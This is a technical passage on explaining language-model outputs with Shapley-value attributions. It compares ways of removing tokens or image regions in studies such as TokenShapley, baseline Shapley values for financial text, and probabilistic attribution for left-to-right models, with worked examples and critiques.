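Prompts that contain a picture allow an unusually direct test of removal, because a vision-language model can also answer a question without one. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this to compare six removal methods in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, a study of why these models sometimes give the usual answer when the picture contradicts it, such as calling a banana yellow when the one shown isn't.

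Their players are the tokens of the question and small regions of the picture. The value function compares the model's answer probabilities with $p_{LM}$, its answer probabilities from the text alone:

$$v(S)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{LM}\,\|\,p_\varnothing)-\mathrm{KL}(p_{LM}\,\|\,p_S)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another distance between sets of probabilities, and $p_\varnothing$ is the answer with all players removed. A positive value means that the coalition moves the answer towards $p_\varnothing$. Unlike TabSHAP's value, this one shows the direction of the change. The text and picture scores are then combined into one number per question, the language prior bias, which is higher when the model relies more on learned language patterns.

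The comparison used Qwen3-VL-4B on 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, with 1,000 coalitions per question. The second column below comes from a separate check, in which the researchers removed the whole picture, kept the question, and measured how far the answer was from $p_{LM}$ (lower is better). The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the questions by bias matched the attention mask's ranking.

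| Removal method | Distance from the text-only answer | Average bias | Rank correlation with the attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | 0.37 | −0.330 | – |
| Padding-token embedding | 1.45 | −0.439 | 0.986 |
| Average embedding | 1.38 | −0.608 | 0.947 |
| Black image | 2.72 | −0.570 | 0.986 |
| Grey image | 3.27 | −0.426 | 0.971 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 | −0.363 | 0.982 |

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues chose the attention mask because it excludes the removed token, while the other methods replace it with something else. A black image is still an image, so the model may reasonably answer "no" when asked whether it contains a dog. Their choice agrees with the experiment by Hase and colleagues, in which the attention mask was one of the two best methods for classifiers. The mask is also useful for left-to-right models, which have no trained blank to use instead.

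The check favours the attention mask, though, because its reference is a prompt without image tokens, which the mask comes closest to reproducing. This reference is fair for removing a whole picture, since a question without a picture is an ordinary input. There is no similar reference for removing one word from a sentence, since deleting "not" from "The film was not bad" gives a different review.

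The study also provides less evidence about words than its six rows suggest. The check removes the entire picture and no words from the question, whereas most coalitions remove some regions and some words at once. In the Shapley calculations, the black, grey and blurred methods apply only to the picture and use the attention mask for text, so only three of the methods treat words differently.

The six methods produced nearly the same rankings, with correlations of at least 0.947, so any of them would probably work for finding the questions that a model answers from habit. The average bias varied from −0.330 to −0.608, so researchers who compare absolute values need to use the same method throughout. The comparison doesn't cover whether the scores of individual words changed, which matters to someone reading a single explanation.

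Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also describe how to extend their value function to longer replies, but they don't test the extension. They would fix the model's original reply, feed it back after each partial prompt, and compute a separate $v(S)$ at each position. One run of the model provides the values for every position, so this adds little computation. But the fixed reply would reveal removed words here too, as "France" did before "Paris".

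### Removing stored entries instead of words

TokenShapley (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has little in common with TokenSHAP, despite the similar name. It is designed to find which part of a supplied document supports a particular word in a reply, such as a year or a name, and it never gives the language model a partial text.

TokenShapley first stores an entry for every token in the document. Each entry contains the token and a vector that an encoder computes from the words before it. To explain a token in the reply, TokenShapley computes a vector from the question and the part of the reply before that token, then finds the stored entries with the closest vectors. A coalition is a set of entries. In the version the researchers tested, its value is 1 if the coalition's closest entry contains the token being explained, and 0 otherwise.

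Suppose the reply is "1997", and the three closest entries contain "1997", "Saturn" and "1997", from closest to farthest. Removing the first entry makes "Saturn" the closest, so the value drops from 1 to 0. The Shapley values are 5/6 for the first entry, −1/6 for "Saturn" and 1/3 for the last one. Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for nearest-neighbour rules, even for long documents.

Removing a word's entry does not remove that word's influence on the other entries. If a document says "The probe was launched in 1997 to explore Saturn", the vector stored with "Saturn" depends on all the words before it, including "1997". Deleting the entry for "1997" leaves that vector unchanged. Erasing a contextual embedding after the model had read the whole review failed for the same reason. Xiao and colleagues suggest that each vector could be computed using only words from the current sentence,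 so that earlier sentences no longer affect it, though earlier words in the same sentence still do. A deleted word can also affect the output through the reply so far, because the model wrote that reply after reading the complete document.

So the vectors still contain information about what TokenShapley removed, and its scores can't show how the language model would respond without a word. They show which entries the nearest-neighbour rule relies on to predict the reply's token. An entry can get a positive score only if it contains the same token as the reply. If a leaflet says "This drug is not safe" and the reply calls the drug "dangerous", the word "not" can't get a positive score, although it determines the answer.

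This matters much less for finding sources. On QuoteSum, where people had marked the passage behind each short answer, TokenShapley found the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama 3, versus 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal vectors. On a smaller set of 197 examples, it scored 82.2% against 70.8%. It also looked up every value correctly in a long list of random keys, but Xiao and colleagues point out that an exact text search would do the same.

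One test did run the language model again. The researchers removed each method's highest-scoring sentences from news articles and measured how much less likely the model's original summary became. The log-probability fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and by 1.38 for ContextCite, which estimates its scores from the effects of removing sentences. ContextCite is built to do well on this measure, but the result still fits the distinction between finding the text that matches a reply and finding the text that produced it.

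### Fluent replacements for financial text

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) instead defends an old form of SHAP, baseline Shapley values, which replaces each removed phrase with a fixed alternative. Chen and Guo choose the alternatives by hand so that the text still reads as a statement about a company.

One of their examples says that a company is a leading AI lending marketplace. The features are "AI" and "lending", and both can be left out without breaking the sentence. A classifier gave these probabilities for two industries:

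| Description of the marketplace | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| leading | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| leading AI | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| leading lending | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| leading AI lending | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For technology, "AI" scores 0.55 and "lending" scores −0.22. For finance, they score −0.31 and 0.48. Most people would expect these signs, and all four texts are ordinary descriptions, so there is little reason to distrust the values used to calculate the scores. But the finance scores don't show an interaction of −0.36 between the words: "AI" lowers the probability of finance by 0.13 on its own and by 0.49 next to "lending".

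Chen and Guo support such explanations with axioms based on financial knowledge. The simplest is that a phrase must not get a negative score if using it instead of its replacement never lowers the output, whatever the other phrases are. Baseline Shapley values satisfy this because they average those changes, none of which is negative. Another axiom is that a phrase that always has a stronger effect must get a higher score. In a sentence about a company's earnings, FinBERT, a classifier for financial text, gave "strong" a score of 0.95 and gave "stable" 0.57 when it replaced "strong".

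The theorems are correct, but their conditions exclude hard cases such as "bad", which lowers the sentiment score on its own and raises it after "not". Axioms about phrases that always raise or always lower the score don't apply to it. An explanation can also match financial intuition and still be wrong. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" scored 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, which Chen and Guo attribute to the company's rapid expansion and heavy investment. But the scores describe FinBERT's response to a few versions of one sentence, and that response may have nothing to do with Tesla's finances.

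Choosing replacements by hand also takes skill and time, and the result can still be ungrammatical, as in their partial text "The company reported strong financial statement". A different neutral phrase would also change the scores. Agreeing on a set of replacements may be worthwhile for a bank that repeatedly analyses similar sentences, but it is harder for a chatbot, whose users can type anything.

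The worked examples all use models that return fixed probabilities. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) consider chatbots whose replies vary, and argue that comparing one reply with another is not enough because any difference could be due to chance. Chen and Guo's condition that "strong" never lowers the output has no clear meaning when the output is a single random reply.

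Rauba and colleagues replace a token with a few of its nearest neighbours in embedding space and generate many replies to the original prompt and to each changed prompt. They then test whether replies to the original and a changed prompt differ more than replies to the same prompt do. This keeps the prompt complete and separates the token's effect from random variation between replies. However, it measures the effect of substituting a similar token rather than removing the token. Because it changes one token at a time, it also misses effects that appear only when two tokens change together.

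When Rauba and colleagues compared the word rankings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation fluctuated with few replies and settled down with more. In a medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. They take this as a sign that the model is stable, but it could equally mean that the test needed more replies to detect an effect.

Chen and Guo's defence and this objection therefore apply to different uses. If a language model must pick one of six industries, its probabilities give every coalition a definite value, so baseline Shapley values work as they do for a classifier. But before applying them to a paragraph of advice, someone must define what counts as a change in the advice, and the financial axioms don't provide that definition.

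### Averaging over every possible token

A left-to-right model already contains what it needs to do without blanks, because it can estimate how likely any complete text is. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this to score each token $p_i$ of a prompt $p$ for a fixed reply $r$:

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r\mid p_{\setminus i})}$$

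The numerator is the probability of the reply given the full prompt. In the denominator, the token at position $i$ is unknown, so the model averages the reply's probability over every token in its vocabulary:

$$P(r\mid p_{\setminus i})=\sum_w P(w\mid p_{\setminus i})\,P(r\mid p_{<i},w,p_{>i})$$

This is close to the method of Kim and colleagues, who used BERT's guesses to fill a gap for a separate classifier. Here one model does both jobs. The difficulty is that it reads from left to right, so it can't directly guess a word from what comes after it. Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to get around this:

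$$P(w\mid p_{\setminus i})\propto P(w\mid p_{<i})\,P(p_{>i}\mid p_{<i},w)$$

The first factor is the probability of $w$ after the preceding words, and the second is the probability of the rest of the prompt given $w$. Suppose the prompt is "The river bank was", the reply is "muddy", and only "river" and "savings" could fill the second position. "Savings" might be three times as likely as "river" after "The", but "bank was" might be three times as likely after "The river" as after "The savings", so the two words have equal weight. If "muddy" has a probability of 0.2 after the prompt with "river" and practically 0 with "savings", the average is 0.1, and "river" scores $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

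The score measures how much more likely the exact reply becomes once we know the token. By Bayes' rule, it also measures how much the reply helps us guess the token. For example, someone who saw "The ___ bank was muddy" would be far more confident that the missing word was "river" than someone who hadn't seen "muddy". A negative score means the reply would have been more likely, on average, with the token unknown.

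Every text in the average is complete, so the model never has to process a gap. But words that are easy to predict from context still score close to zero, as they usually did with BERT's guesses, because the score can't exceed $-\ln P(p_i\mid p_{\setminus i})$. In most of their results, Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero usually had few plausible alternatives.

They tested eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. In one prompt, the tokenizer had split the opening label, "Passage", into "Pass" and "age". "age" had a negative score for a muddled reply by Llama 3.2, and the model's top alternative was "entence". Changing the label to either "Sentence" or "Passentence" produced a coherent answer. The score had pointed to a useful change, though an editor would not have thought of it. The example also shows that an average over single tokens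 can include words that don't exist.

On standard tests, the new scores usually did better than, or nearly as well as, five other methods, including LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. Seven prompts are too few to establish a general advantage, and the tests replace tokens, which may favor a method based on replacement.

The scores are not Shapley values, because the method changes one token at a time and keeps the others fixed. For "not bad", it would compare the phrase with "very bad" and "not good" but never with a text in which both words are unknown. Extending the method to coalitions would require averaging over every combination of tokens that could fill the gaps. Even with one gap at a time, a prompt of twenty tokens takes about a million runs, because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. Exact Shapley values for twenty words take about as many. Shilpika and colleagues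 expect to reduce the number of runs by using only the most likely tokens, as Kim and colleagues did with BERT.
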